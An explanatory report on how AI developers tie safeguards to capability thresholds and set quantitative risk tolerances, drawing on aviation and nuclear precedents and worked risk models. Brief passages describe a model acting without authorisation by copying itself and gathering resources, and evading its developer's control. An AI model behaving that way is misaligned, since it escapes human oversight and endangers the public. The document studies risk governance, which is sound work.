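# Matching AI safeguards to capability levels and showing that risk stays within a set tolerance

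## What it means to tie safeguards to capabilities

A frontier safety framework is a developer's published policy on how it assesses and limits catastrophic risks from its most capable AI models. Twelve companies published or updated such a policy in 2025, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Anthropic's first framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2023), covers harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage that a model directly causes and that would not have happened without it. Such harm could come from people who misuse a model, or from a model that acts without authorisation, for example by copying itself to other computers and gathering resources there.

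Several developers have built their frameworks around if-then commitments. Each promises to have certain safeguards in place if a model has a certain dangerous capability, and to hold back release or further development until it does. The reasoning behind this promise starts with a test result, which is used to judge whether the model has reached a capability threshold. The threshold determines which safeguards are required. The last step is to compare the risk that remains when those safeguards work as intended with a level fixed in advance.

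### The chain, link by link

A model's uplift is how much it increases a person's chance of causing harm, compared with what they could do without it. The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), a primer from a US foreign-policy think tank, describes an ideal experiment to test whether a developer's new model could help a novice make a biological weapon. The experiment would recruit determined people with no relevant training and give them basic equipment. One group would have the model, while the other would have only search engines, textbooks and similar resources. The difference in their success rates would be the model's uplift.

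Nobody can run that experiment, since it would involve making and releasing a weapon. Researchers can have volunteers do comparable laboratory work on something harmless, but this is slow and expensive. More often, they ask the model biology questions that are easier than the real task. A model that does badly on these questions would probably be little help to someone making a weapon, but a good score doesn't show that a model would be helpful.

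The capability threshold is the level of dangerous ability at which the framework requires stronger safeguards. In the Carnegie Endowment's example, a model reaches it when its advice would give a malicious person a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. A developer that learns this only after the model has reached the threshold has no time to prepare, so it also needs early-warning evaluations, which are tests meant to show that a model is nearing the threshold. A response plan sets out what the developer will do after such a warning, by when, and who decides.

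Two kinds of safeguard then apply. Deployment measures govern how the model is used. They include training it to refuse dangerous requests, screening its inputs and outputs with smaller programs called classifiers, monitoring its use, and limiting who may have an account. Containment measures limit who can obtain the model and what it can reach. The most important protect the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, because anyone who has them can train the model to stop refusing. For a model that might act on its own, containment also includes isolating it from other systems.

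In *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), METR, a research organisation that tests AI models and was then called ARC Evals, distinguishes the safeguards needed to build a model from those needed to deploy it. In its weapons example, a developer needs strong information security before it can safely even build a model that could help users with weapons, and monitoring and restrictions before it can safely deploy one. According to the paper, a developer that cannot stop users from getting this help must not deploy the model, even to its own staff. If it cannot protect the weights, it must secure them as well as it can and build no more models with that ability until its security improves.

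How strong the safeguards must be depends on a risk model, which is a step-by-step account of how a capability leads to harm, with a probability or size attached to each step. Here the steps would run from the number of people who want such a weapon, through their chance of getting useful advice from the model, to their chance of completing the project. Suppose, using invented figures, that the risk model gives a 1 in 1,000 chance per year that a release without safeguards would lead to a mass-casualty attack that would not otherwise occur. This is the inherent risk, the risk before safeguards are counted. Suppose also that the risk tolerance, the level stated in advance that must not be exceeded, is 1 in 20,000 per year. The safeguards then have to cut the risk twentyfold, for instance by stopping 19 of every 20 attempts that would have succeeded. This required level of measured performance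 is the control threshold. If the safeguards stop only 9 in 10, the residual risk, which is the risk left after they are counted, is 1 in 10,000 per year, twice the tolerance.

The arithmetic assumes that every attempt is equally dangerous. The attempts that get through may well come from the most skilled people, in which case the residual risk is higher than calculated. Even so, tolerance, capability and safeguards remain linked. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) gives the general rule that any two of the tolerance, the capability threshold and the control threshold determine the third. The paper adds that developers have few safeguards to choose from against the gravest risks, so in practice the main thing they can vary is the model's capability.

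A tolerance for one model and one hazard also has to fit within a limit on total risk. If ten developers each released three models with a risk of 1 in 20,000 per year, and the risks simply added up, the total would be about 1 in 670 per year. A global risk tolerance is a single ceiling on total risk across all hazards, models and developers, from which the smaller tolerances are derived. Some companies instead consider marginal risk, the risk one model adds given the other models and tools already available. Under that approach, a competitor's dangerous model makes a company's own model look safer. Anthropic avoided this effect in 2023 by measuring risk against a baseline of search engines and textbooks that left out other companies' language models, to avoid a "race to the bottom".

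The final comparison is made in a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a stated setting. In the weapons example, the safety case would have to cover every step, from the tests that place the model above or below the threshold to the evidence that the safeguards stop 19 attempts in 20.

### Why capability, and why it is only a proxy

A rule could instead depend on the size of a model, which regulators usually measure by the computation used to train it. The EU's AI Act uses a line of 10^25 operations to identify general-purpose models that may pose systemic risk. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, see a role for such lines as a first filter, because a developer can measure training compute easily and forecast it early. But compute works badly as a trigger for particular safeguards because,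 as the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, explains in *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), better algorithms make it possible to build a dangerous model with less compute than before. A fixed line can therefore miss small capable models while flagging many large harmless ones for evaluation. Models also improve after their initial training, through refinement for particular tasks or more computing time per answer, and Bengio and colleagues report that these improvements account for a growing part of recent progress.

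A fixed date is also a poor trigger for safeguards, because nobody knows when a model will first be able to guide a novice through making a weapon, and experts disagree widely about it. They don't have to agree on a date if developers promise to add safeguards when a model reaches that capability. The safeguards will come soon if the capability does, and if it never comes, developers will have to do little more than test for it. Waiting until a model's release would also leave out the period before it, when a thief could already take the weights. The UK government, in *Emerging Processes for Frontier AI Safety* (2023), warned that merely possessing some models may be dangerous.

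In the same document the UK government called capabilities "the key driver of risk", but capabilities alone do not determine how large the risk is. Two models with identical knowledge of biology would get the same score on a test but pose very different risks if one were behind a service that vets its users and logs their requests and the other were free for anyone to download. Koessler and colleagues say risk also depends on the number, capacity and willingness of malicious actors and on how prepared society is. Tighter control of laboratory reagents, for example, would make both models less dangerous without changing either score.

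A threshold that ignores all this can be too strict where other barriers would have prevented the harm anyway. Koessler and colleagues also warn that a company that sets its thresholds hazard by hazard may unknowingly accept far more risk from one capability than from another. *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025) instead defines its categories by expected harm and fixes the safeguards for each category in advance.

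The test is only a proxy for the capability. A model may do poorly because the testers prompted it badly or gave it too few tools, and a determined user might later get better results. A model may also do well because it memorised similar questions during training.

Safeguards are tied to capabilities rather than directly to risk because estimates of AI risk are still poor. Aviation regulators can use long records and well-understood faults to set an acceptable rate of catastrophic failure, while AI developers have little historical data and may face new kinds of failure. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend that a company first state how much risk is acceptable, use that figure and a risk model to help set a capability threshold, and then rely mainly on the threshold in its decisions. This seems a reasonable compromise, but a company that sets its threshold without the risk figure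 and model may have no idea how much risk it accepts there, however clear the threshold is.

### From the first policy to the Seoul commitments

The idea took shape in the autumn of 2023. METR had been advising several parties on what it called responsible scaling policies, and Anthropic put its own into effect on 19 September, crediting METR and the researcher Paul Christiano. Anthropic modelled its AI safety levels (ASL) on the US government's biosafety levels for handling dangerous biological materials. Each level paired a set of capabilities with the containment measures a developer needs to store a model that has them and the deployment measures it needs to let anyone use the model.

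| Level | What the model can do | Containment measures | Deployment measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASL-1 | Nothing that could lead to catastrophe (a chess program, for example) | None | None |
| ASL-2 | Early signs of dangerous ability, too unreliable to be useful in practice | Security against opportunistic attackers; tests for signs of ASL-3 | Refusal training, usage rules, channels for reporting faults |
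| ASL-3 | Substantially raises the risk of catastrophic misuse, or shows low-level autonomy | Theft of the weights unlikely for non-state attackers and expensive for states | Automated detection of misuse, attacks on the safeguards by outside-calibre experts, fast repair of weaknesses |

Anthropic classified Claude 2, its model at the time, as ASL-2. It did not define ASL-4 but promised to do so before training any ASL-3 model. It also committed to pause training or delay release whenever its models' capabilities exceeded what its safeguards could handle.

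A month later, ahead of the AI Safety Summit it hosted in November, the UK government published *Emerging Processes*, a list of voluntary practices for companies to consider. Several of them linked safeguards to evaluation results. Companies would set risk thresholds in advance and translate them into observations specific enough that different people with the same information would agree whether a model had crossed one. They would commit to particular mitigations at each threshold and prepare to pause if those were not ready. They would also assess the residual risk after putting the mitigations in place, since measures agreed beforehand are a forecast of what will be needed and might turn out to be too weak.

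In May 2024, at the next summit, in Seoul, 16 companies turned much of this into voluntary commitments. The signatories included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu.ai. According to the text archived in AGORA as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), they agreed to set thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable", and to explain how they chose them. They would continue developing or deploying a model only if they judged that the residual risk would stay below the thresholds. In the extreme case, they would not develop or deploy it at all.

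The signatories could define a threshold by capabilities, by estimates of risk, by the safeguards in place or by the setting in which people use the model. Most frameworks since have used capabilities, so a company can name an intolerable capability without stating an intolerable level of risk. In July 2026, reviewers for the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause, as Axios reported in *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026).

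A first check on any framework is whether it makes clear which safeguard follows which test result. Google DeepMind's first framework listed dangerous capability levels and a range of mitigations, but left the company to decide case by case which mitigation went with which level. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), an assessment of twelve developers, also found commitments too vague for outsiders to predict what a company would do.

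Anthropic's table did much better on this point, since a reader could look up what ASL-3 required. But a precise requirement may be too weak. In early 2025, Campos and colleagues knew of no developer that had explicitly set a risk tolerance in terms of probability and severity. Bengio and colleagues found no established way to validate, before release, a developer's decision that a risk is acceptable. It is therefore harder to show that safeguards, at the strength they actually reach, keep the risk within the tolerance than to specify what they must do.

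## How a tolerable level of risk can be set

The weapons example used an invented tolerance of 1 in 20,000 per year, and the required strength of the safeguards depended on it. If the tolerance had been 1 in 2,000, safeguards that stopped half of the attempts would have been enough. No test of a model can show which figure is right. Someone has to judge how much risk people should accept in return for the benefits of AI, and express that judgement in a form that developers can compare with an estimate of risk.

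### What a tolerance has to state

The most complete form of risk tolerance gives a probability and a severity of harm over a fixed period. Campos and colleagues at SaferAI, an AI risk management organisation, suggest the pattern "less than X% chance of $Y million in economic damage per year". A developer could fill in 1% and $500 million. A developer that uses the same units for every hazard can see whether it is accepting more risk from cyberattacks than from biological weapons.

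Multiplying the two numbers into a single average loses information, though. A 1% annual chance of an accident that kills 1,000 people averages ten deaths a year, and so does a 1 in 100,000 annual chance of one that kills a million, yet few people would call them equally bad. According to Koessler and colleagues, regulators who limit deaths set several pairs of numbers more often than a single average, so that they can permit a lower probability for larger accidents.

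When the size of a harm is hard to quantify, a developer can describe the event in words and limit only its probability. SaferAI gives the example of "no more than 10% chance per year" that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. This would be a generous limit, since a 10% annual risk over ten years gives a 65% chance of at least one such event. The description also needs to be specific about severity, because "damage to critical infrastructure" covers both an hour's power cut in one town and a month without electricity across a whole country.

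A standard can define tolerable risk in words, without a number. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025) tells developers to set tolerance thresholds, and quotes a rule from NIST, the US standards agency, as an example. Under that rule, developers should stop development and deployment where "catastrophic risks are present" until they can manage those risks sufficiently. This could be read as forbidding any model whose catastrophic risk is above zero, or as allowing any model whose developer believes it is managing the risk.

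Some frameworks set a capability threshold instead of a risk tolerance. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* gave one developer 7% for setting a risk tolerance because readers could only infer one from its thresholds. The developer's threshold for weapons was a model that would let a non-expert reliably produce and deploy a weapon. This describes what the model can do, but doesn't specify what annual chance of an attack the developer would accept.

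A tolerance also needs limits of time, place and cause. Aviation regulators count risk per flight hour and nuclear regulators per reactor-year. Koessler and colleagues suggest twelve months for AI, but point out that a biological weapon may take several years to develop, so the deaths could fall outside the period. A developer could solve this by counting the harm in the year when the model gave the help. Since the harm could occur anywhere, the tolerance may have to cover the whole world. The limit on cause should at least require that the harm would not have happened without the model, which lawyers call the "but for" test. That test alone would include a vast number of harms to which the model contributed only marginally, so a tolerance might cover only direct effects, such as an attack by a user, and exclude harm to workers whom AI displaces.

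### Which harms count as catastrophic

Lawmakers and companies have been much more precise about severity than about probability. The State of California's *California SB 53* (2025), a law on large AI developers, defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, in a single incident. The model must have done one of three things:

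- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carried out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it
- evaded the control of its developer or user

The definition excludes risks from information that people could find in much the same form outside an AI model. Legislators chose the figure of 50 during the bill's passage. The figure was 100 people in an earlier committee analysis for the California State Assembly and 50 in the Assembly's September 2025 analysis.

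OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets a much higher threshold. It defines severe harm as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage, which is close to Anthropic's 2023 threshold. In May 2026, OpenAI added the *Frontier Governance Framework* to explain how it complies with the new laws, and described the older framework as still the foundation for managing the most serious risks (OpenAI, 2026). The newer framework uses figures close to California's, although it mentions 50 fatalities where the law also counts serious injuries.

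| Text | Harm to people | Financial harm | What it says about probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| State of California, SB 53 | More than 50 dead or seriously injured in one incident | More than $1 billion | The risk is "foreseeable and material" |
| OpenAI, *Preparedness Framework* | Thousands dead or gravely injured | Hundreds of billions of dollars | Safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk |
| OpenAI, *Frontier Governance Framework* | More than 50 dead in one incident | $1 billion | The remaining risk is within "acceptable levels" |

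None of these is a risk tolerance, because none limits how likely the harm may be. Engineers could not work out how high to build a sea wall just from knowing that a serious flood is one that covers 1,000 homes. They would also need to know whether such a flood is acceptable once in 100 years or only once in 10,000. Similarly, two developers could both follow OpenAI's definition of severe harm while one accepted a 5% annual chance of it and the other accepted a 1-in-a-million chance.

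The phrase "foreseeable and material" in the last column excludes far-fetched and trivial risks but gives no figure for the rest. The online post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* criticises OpenAI's standard for safeguards against misuse because it is "very unclear what level of assurance would suffice". In its newer framework, OpenAI says that it estimates the severity and probability of harm from weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. It also says that it applies safety margins, for example by treating a model as over a threshold when it cannot rule this out. But it publishes no maximum probability, so outsiders cannot check an estimate against a limit.

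### What other industries accept

In US aviation, a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should happen no more than once per billion flight hours. The International Federation of Airworthiness explains how this number comes about. The objective for all of an aircraft's systems together is less than one accident per 10 million hours. On the assumption that a typical large aircraft has 100 failure conditions that could cause a fatal accident, each gets a hundredth of the total:

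(1 in 10 million) ÷ 100 = 1 in 1 billion per flight hour

Campos and colleagues convert this limit into one catastrophe per 114,155 plane-years for a single failure condition, where a plane-year is 8,760 hours in the air. The objective for the whole aircraft is one accident in about 1,142 plane-years. *AC 25.1309-1B*, a circular from the US aviation regulator, the FAA, gives manufacturers guidance on applying the limit, including sections on calculating the average probability per flight hour and on justifying the assumptions and data.

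The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission defined its safety goals by comparison with risks that people already face. For an average individual near a plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1% of the risk of prompt death from all other accidents. For the area's population, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant's operation should not exceed 0.1% of the risk from all other causes. If other accidents killed a hypothetical 5 in every 10,000 people a year, the plant could add at most 5 in 10 million. The goals were set out in a policy statement rather than a regulation, but the commission used them in developing its guidelines for deciding when existing plants need new safety equipment.

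British nuclear regulation uses two limits. A plant's annual risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 and "broadly acceptable" below 1 in a million. Between the two, the operator must make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), which means adding safety measures until the cost of the next one would be grossly disproportionate to its benefit. An operator might well have to pay £2 million for a measure that prevents £1 million of expected harm, which it could refuse to do under ordinary cost-benefit analysis. Koessler and colleagues report complaints that the principle is vague, encourages harmful caution and stifles innovation. For AI, ALARP would at least correct a weakness of a single limit, which gives a developer no reason to reduce risk further once its estimate is just below the limit.

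Limits on each person's risk of death work poorly for AI because they don't cap how many people could die at once. Many regulators set the limit at 1 in a million per year. If everyone on Earth bore that much risk from AI, about 8,000 people would die in an average year. But the same limit would permit a 0.1% chance each year of a disaster that killed one in every thousand people, or about 8 million, because each person's risk would still be 1 in a million.

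Limits on accidents that kill many people at once are a better model, but they vary widely. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the acceptable probability of an accident with 1,000 deaths ranged from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion per year. The first figure comes from British rules on transporting dangerous substances, and the second from Swiss rules for fixed installations and tunnels. Under the British rules, anything above 1 in 10,000 is unacceptable.

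The Dutch nuclear regulator sets stricter limits for larger accidents. It allows a probability of 1 in 100,000 per year for an accident with ten deaths, and divides that limit by 100 each time the number of deaths rises tenfold. Applied to AI, the formula would allow a probability of 1 in 2.5 million per year for an incident with 50 deaths, which is roughly California's threshold. For an incident with 1,000 deaths, at the low end of OpenAI's definition, the limit would be 1 in a billion per year. These limits are for single installations, so they can't be applied directly to a worldwide total. Still, under this formula, the choice of harm threshold can change the acceptable probability by a factor of 400.

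### Weighing harms against benefits

Regulators have set risk limits in three main ways. Some based them on the risks people accept in daily life, such as driving, or on those society accepts from a comparable industry, as the NRC did when it compared nuclear power with coal. Most appear to have copied limits from other industries or countries. Few have carried out a systematic cost-benefit analysis, although Koessler and colleagues think AI may need one because there may be no other industry with comparable benefits.

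Shipping regulators estimated how much economic benefit aviation produces for each death, using company revenue as the measure of benefit, and applied the same ratio to ships. To illustrate with invented figures, if aviation earned $5 billion for each death, an AI industry that earned $50 billion a year would be allowed ten deaths a year, or a 1% annual chance of an accident that killed 1,000 people.

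A risk allowance based on revenue could be too small, because revenue leaves out many of AI's most important benefits, such as basic scientific advances. It could also be too large, because if the industry's revenue grew tenfold, its allowance would too, including for risks to people who had never bought anything from it.

A second choice is whether the cost of reducing risk should affect the tolerance. A regulator can set a looser tolerance where safeguards are expensive, or it can follow the British approach, which sets the upper limit regardless of cost and considers cost only in deciding how much further an operator must reduce risk below that limit. The British approach seems better suited to catastrophic harm, because a company could otherwise argue that a risk was tolerable simply because it had found no cheap way to reduce it.

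The third choice is how to treat uncertainty, since the estimates of harm, benefit and cost may all be wrong. A tolerance may be loose enough to let a dangerous model through or strict enough to hold back a safe and useful one. Koessler and colleagues recommend a margin of safety that grows with the size and irreversibility of the harm. For example, if the tolerance is 1 in 2,000 per year and the risk estimate could be ten times too low, the estimate must be 1 in 20,000 or less.

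### Sharing out a global tolerance

A limit for one company makes sense only as part of a total. Suppose that governments set a global risk tolerance of 1% per year for a catastrophe caused by AI. Nobody has adopted this figure, but it is easy to work with. Over ten years, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be

1 − 0.99^10 ≈ 9.6%

so anyone who finds a 1 in 10 chance per decade too high has to start from a lower annual figure. To keep the ten-year total to 1%, the annual tolerance would have to be about 0.1%.

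Suppose next that five developers build such models and their risks are independent. An equal share is about 0.2% each (0.2008% after accounting for the small chance of two catastrophes in one year). If each developer divides its share equally among four hazards, such as the cyberattacks, weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control in OpenAI's newer framework, each hazard gets about 0.05%, or 1 in 2,000 per year.

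The number of developers is uncertain. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* estimates that five to eight companies fall under SB 53. A regulator would be wise to hold back part of the total tolerable risk for smaller or foreign developers, and for hazards nobody has thought of yet.

| How the 1% is shared | Each developer, per year | Each of its four hazards, per year |
|---|---|---|
| Five developers | 0.2% (1 in 500) | 0.05% (1 in 2,000) |
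| Eight developers | 0.125% (1 in 800) | 0.031% (1 in 3,200) |
| Five developers, half held back | 0.1% (1 in 1,000) | 0.025% (1 in 4,000) |

Each share has to cover all the models a developer has in use. If each model is allowed the 1 in 20,000 risk from the earlier example, a developer with ten models in use would reach its 1 in 2,000 share for weapons.

Equal shares are simple but not required. US space-launch rules once limited the risks from explosive debris, toxic release and blast to 30 in a million each. The regulator later replaced these limits with a combined limit of 100 in a million, about the same total. A combined limit lets an operator accept more of a risk that is hard to reduce if it accepts less of another. An AI developer with good defences against weapons misuse and poor ones against cyberattacks could allot more of its 0.2% to cyberattacks, provided that it measured both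 harms on the same scale.

Even if the risks are linked, the chance of at least one catastrophe can never be greater than the sum of the separate chances, though several catastrophes might happen in the same year if one trick defeated every company's safeguards. A more serious problem is an attack that uses two models together when neither would be enough alone. Each developer could miss that risk by looking only at its own model.

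A 1% ceiling is loose by the standards of other industries. If a catastrophe means at least 1,000 deaths, a single share of 1 in 2,000 is five times the threshold for unacceptable risk in the British rules for dangerous cargo. Even the smallest share in the table would be far too large under the Dutch formula. A government could still defend 1% by pointing to exceptional benefits from AI, but it would have to make that argument openly.

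### Who should decide

No company can work out its own share, because the share depends on how many other companies there are and how much risk they take. Companies also have a conflict of interest, since they earn the revenue from a release while other people bear most of the harm. For this reason, both Koessler and colleagues and Campos and colleagues would leave the decision to regulators. Campos and colleagues add that the process should be democratic, citing aviation, where a public agency rather than the manufacturers sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic failures.

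Regulators have mostly not set a tolerable level of risk for AI. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) finds that the EU's AI Act and California's law call for risk assessments but largely leave the methods undefined. Until regulators set a level, each company sets its own tolerance whenever it decides that its safeguards are good enough for release, even if it never writes the number down. Campos and colleagues ask companies, in the meantime, to state this tolerance explicitly, consult the public about it, and justify departing far from the norms of other industries.

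Estimating a risk and deciding whether to accept it are separate jobs. Companies know what their models can do and how people use them, while governments have intelligence about malicious groups and weak points in society, so a good estimate needs information from both. The decision to accept the risk belongs to those who would bear it. Even a national regulator is an imperfect judge, because an American agency that tolerated a 1% risk of a pandemic would also be accepting it for people in other countries.

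The NRC's work on its safety goals is a precedent for public consultation. For AI, *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) points to proposals for public input and for panels that bring together different interests, mainly for harms that tests of a model's performance don't reveal. It lists how to tie acceptance criteria to actual harms as a question that is still open.

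The most relevant surveys ask how likely a catastrophe is, not how much likelihood people would accept. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gathered the judgements of 272 experts on 24 risks. For 18 of them, the experts put the chance of a catastrophic outcome, such as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, above 10% between 2025 and 2030. They expected several risks to stay at 10% or more even after mitigation, a level the study calls unacceptable under most risk-governance frameworks. A 10% chance over five years is about 2.1% a year, so by these estimates a single risk would be about twice the entire 1% ceiling.

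In a 2023 survey, 1,321 AI researchers estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power. Their median answer was 5% and their mean was 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). For the same study, people who had chosen to attend an event at Harvard answered a similar question before it began, and their mean answer was 50.5%.

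Neither result measures anyone's tolerance. Of two researchers who answer 5%, one may want all development to stop, while the other may think the risk is worth taking to get new medicines. A useful survey would describe a harm, a period and the expected benefits, and ask respondents for the highest probability they would accept. It would also have to test whether they understand very small probabilities and whether they would answer differently if the risk fell on others.

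### Objections to a numerical tolerance

Many critics begin by pointing out that there is no accident record from which to calculate a rate. Waiting for one would not help much, because a developer would need about 6,000 years of operation without a catastrophe to show from experience alone, with 95% confidence, that a risk is below 1 in 2,000 per year.

The nuclear industry faced a similar difficulty. In 1975 the NRC's Reactor Safety Study broke reactor accidents down into smaller failures, gave each a probability and combined the probabilities. Jackson and colleagues warn that this method assumes engineers can identify most failures in advance, which is much harder for a general-purpose model in an open-ended setting. They describe an adapted method that gives broad bands of risk and records its assumptions. The objection therefore applies more to the estimates than to the tolerance itself,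 since people can decide that a 1% annual chance of a pandemic is too high before anyone can measure how close a model comes to it.

Extreme outcomes make it hard to set a tolerance even where risk estimates exist. A tolerance for incidents with more than 50 deaths treats one that kills 60 people the same as one that kills 60 million, although the second may account for nearly all of the expected deaths. Limits that tighten as the number of deaths rises, as in the Dutch rule, partly solve this. But the strictest limits are the hardest to check, and nobody can credibly claim to distinguish a risk of 1 in a billion from 1 in 10 million for a new kind of AI model. Jackson and colleagues describe an alternative that requires firm guarantees against a few categorically unacceptable events and uses probabilities for the rest. This works better for extreme outcomes, if developers can find safeguards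 strong enough to support a guarantee.

Critics also say that a risk tolerance does not account for a model's benefits. In a well-designed system, the regulator considers those benefits when setting the limit, and a greater expected benefit can justify a looser one. A company should not then be able to exceed the limit by pointing to the value of its product. Some would go further and weigh costs and benefits for every release. Ziosi and colleagues think cost-benefit analysis is poorly suited to safety-critical decisions when uncertainty is high, because it handles public goods poorly, as well as harms that nobody can price. A related complaint is that AI, like electricity, has too many uses for its developers to be responsible for them all. Koessler and colleagues partly agree, and suggest that limits on developers make most sense where a single event could cause large-scale harm and no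 downstream company could be held responsible.

The hardest objection to answer is false precision. An estimate of 0.04% looks like a measurement even when it rests on a few experts' guesses, and a company whose limit is 0.05% has an incentive to prefer experts who guess low. Fixing the tolerance before testing stops the company from deciding afterward that whatever risk it found is acceptable, but the company then has more reason to push the estimate down. Koessler and colleagues suggest using more assessors, including some from outside the company, and having different people judge each step of an attack so that none of them controls the total. Regulators can also make their own estimates. Doubts about the estimates would remain, so Koessler and colleagues want companies to rely mainly on capability thresholds for now.

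A company that describes risk only in words avoids false precision but still accepts some probability of catastrophe. If it states that probability as 0.05%, a critic who thinks the true risk is 0.5% can say how much they disagree and ask which assumption explains the difference.

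## From a tolerance to a required strength of safeguards

A risk tolerance limits harm in the world, but a developer's engineers can directly change only things like how often a model refuses a dangerous request or how hard its weights are to steal. The relationship between the tolerance, the capability threshold and the control threshold connects the two. Once someone has set the tolerance and tests have shown what the model can do, the minimum strength of safeguards follows.

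Campos and colleagues illustrate this with a fictional rule for Cybench, a set of 40 hacking exercises. If a model solves 60% of them, its developer must reach security level 3 to keep the annual risk of more than $500 million in economic damage below 1%. Security level 3 comes from a scale that RAND, a US research institute, devised for protecting model weights from theft. The 60% score is the capability threshold, security level 3 is the control threshold, and the 1% limit on annual risk is the tolerance.

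If one of the three changes, another must change too. If the tolerance fell to 0.1%, the developer would need better security or a less capable model. If the developer could not raise its security above level 2, Campos and colleagues would require it to halt development until its safeguards were strong enough.

The example covers only theft. A developer that sold access to the same model would also need a control threshold for its use, such as a maximum number of conversations per month in which users bypass the model's refusals. Setting this number first lets the developer decide how much protection it needs before choosing between classifiers, vetting and other measures. The example also does not explain why level 3 is enough at 60%. To show that, the developer needs a quantitative risk model.

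### Taking a risk model apart

Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, calculate the expected yearly harm from each kind of attack as

attempts per year × probability of success × harm per success

They calculate the harm in a world with the model and subtract the harm in a world without AI, which gives the harm that the model adds. They then multiply this by an exposure factor that depends on how the developer releases the model. The factor is 1 for a public API and lower if the developer restricts access. It can be above 1 for a model with downloadable weights, because people can remove its protections.

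The probability of success is usually a product too. An attacker may have to get into a network, run a program there, spread to other machines and steal the data. If each of these four steps has a 70% chance of working once the earlier ones have worked, the whole attack has a 24% chance. Alternative routes raise the odds. An attacker who gets in by deceiving an employee 40% of the time and through a software flaw 30% of the time, independently, has a 58% chance of getting in. A safeguard that completely blocked the first route would only lower that chance to 30%.

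Suppose the tolerance is $10 million in expected yearly harm and a developer has two models, A and B. All the figures in this table are invented.

| | No AI | Model A, unprotected | Model B, unprotected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts per year | 1,000 | 1,500 | 3,500 |
| Chance of success | 5% | 10% | 30% |
| Harm per success | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| Expected yearly harm | $50 million | $150 million | $1,050 million |
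| Harm the model adds | – | $100 million | $1 billion |
| Highest exposure that meets the tolerance | – | 10% | 1% |

Model A adds ten times the tolerated harm, so its safeguards have to cut exposure to a tenth. Model B adds a hundred times the tolerated harm and needs a cut to a hundredth. The same calculation can also solve for the permitted harm or the tolerance. If the best available safeguards only cut exposure to 5%, the developer can release a model that adds up to $200 million of harm when unprotected. If it releases Model B with those safeguards anyway, it in effect accepts a tolerance of $50 million.

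Anterola and colleagues calculate exposure by multiplying four shares: the share of attackers who get access, the share of the model's ability that survives the safeguards, the share of the normal volume of work that attackers can still do, and the share of misuse that goes undetected. They then add leakage, which covers ways around the whole system. An exposure of 1% is therefore not the same as refusing 99 of every 100 dangerous requests. If the four shares were 20%, 50%, 50% and 20%, their product would be 1%, just within Model B's limit. Leakage of 1% would double the exposure and break the limit, however good the other defences were. This calculation underestimates exposure if the same skilled attackers tend to get past several defences.

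### A calculation for cybercrime

In July 2026, Anterola and colleagues applied the formula to a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026. They started from an estimate that cybercrime without AI costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90% confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. The estimate drew on a British survey of businesses, an American survey of individuals and global spending on security. It includes the cost of defence but leaves out stolen intellectual property and damaged reputations. They treated the $16.6 billion in losses reported to the FBI in 2024 as a lower bound.

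The paper divides the $500 billion among ten kinds of attack at five levels of skill, and estimates what public access to the model would add to each. For ransomware attacks on large companies, in which criminals lock up a victim's data and demand payment, it assumes 50,000 attempts a year without AI. The model would add 10%, or 5,000 attempts. Of these, 60% would succeed and cost $4 million each, for a total of $12 billion. The 60% comes from a test by the UK's AI Security Institute, in which Mythos Preview completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in 6 of 10 runs.

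| Type of attack, from least to most skilled | Yearly harm without AI | Harm the model adds |
|---|---|---|
| Mass phishing and common malware | $120 billion | $26.4 billion |
| Business email fraud, ransomware against smaller firms | $140 billion | $23.25 billion |
| Ransomware and data theft at large companies | $150 billion | $18 billion |
| Attacks with unknown software flaws or through suppliers | $60 billion | $0.24 billion |
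| Attacks on critical infrastructure or whole countries | $30 billion | $0.01 billion |
| Total | $500 billion | $67.9 billion |

Dividing the limit on added harm by the added harm under public access gives the share of exposure that safeguards can allow. To keep added harm below $1 billion a year, exposure has to fall to 1 ÷ 67.9, or about 1.5%, of what it would be with public access. For a limit of $500 million, it has to fall to about 0.74%. Anterola and colleagues present these figures as targets for auditors to check and do not claim that any company's safeguards meet them.

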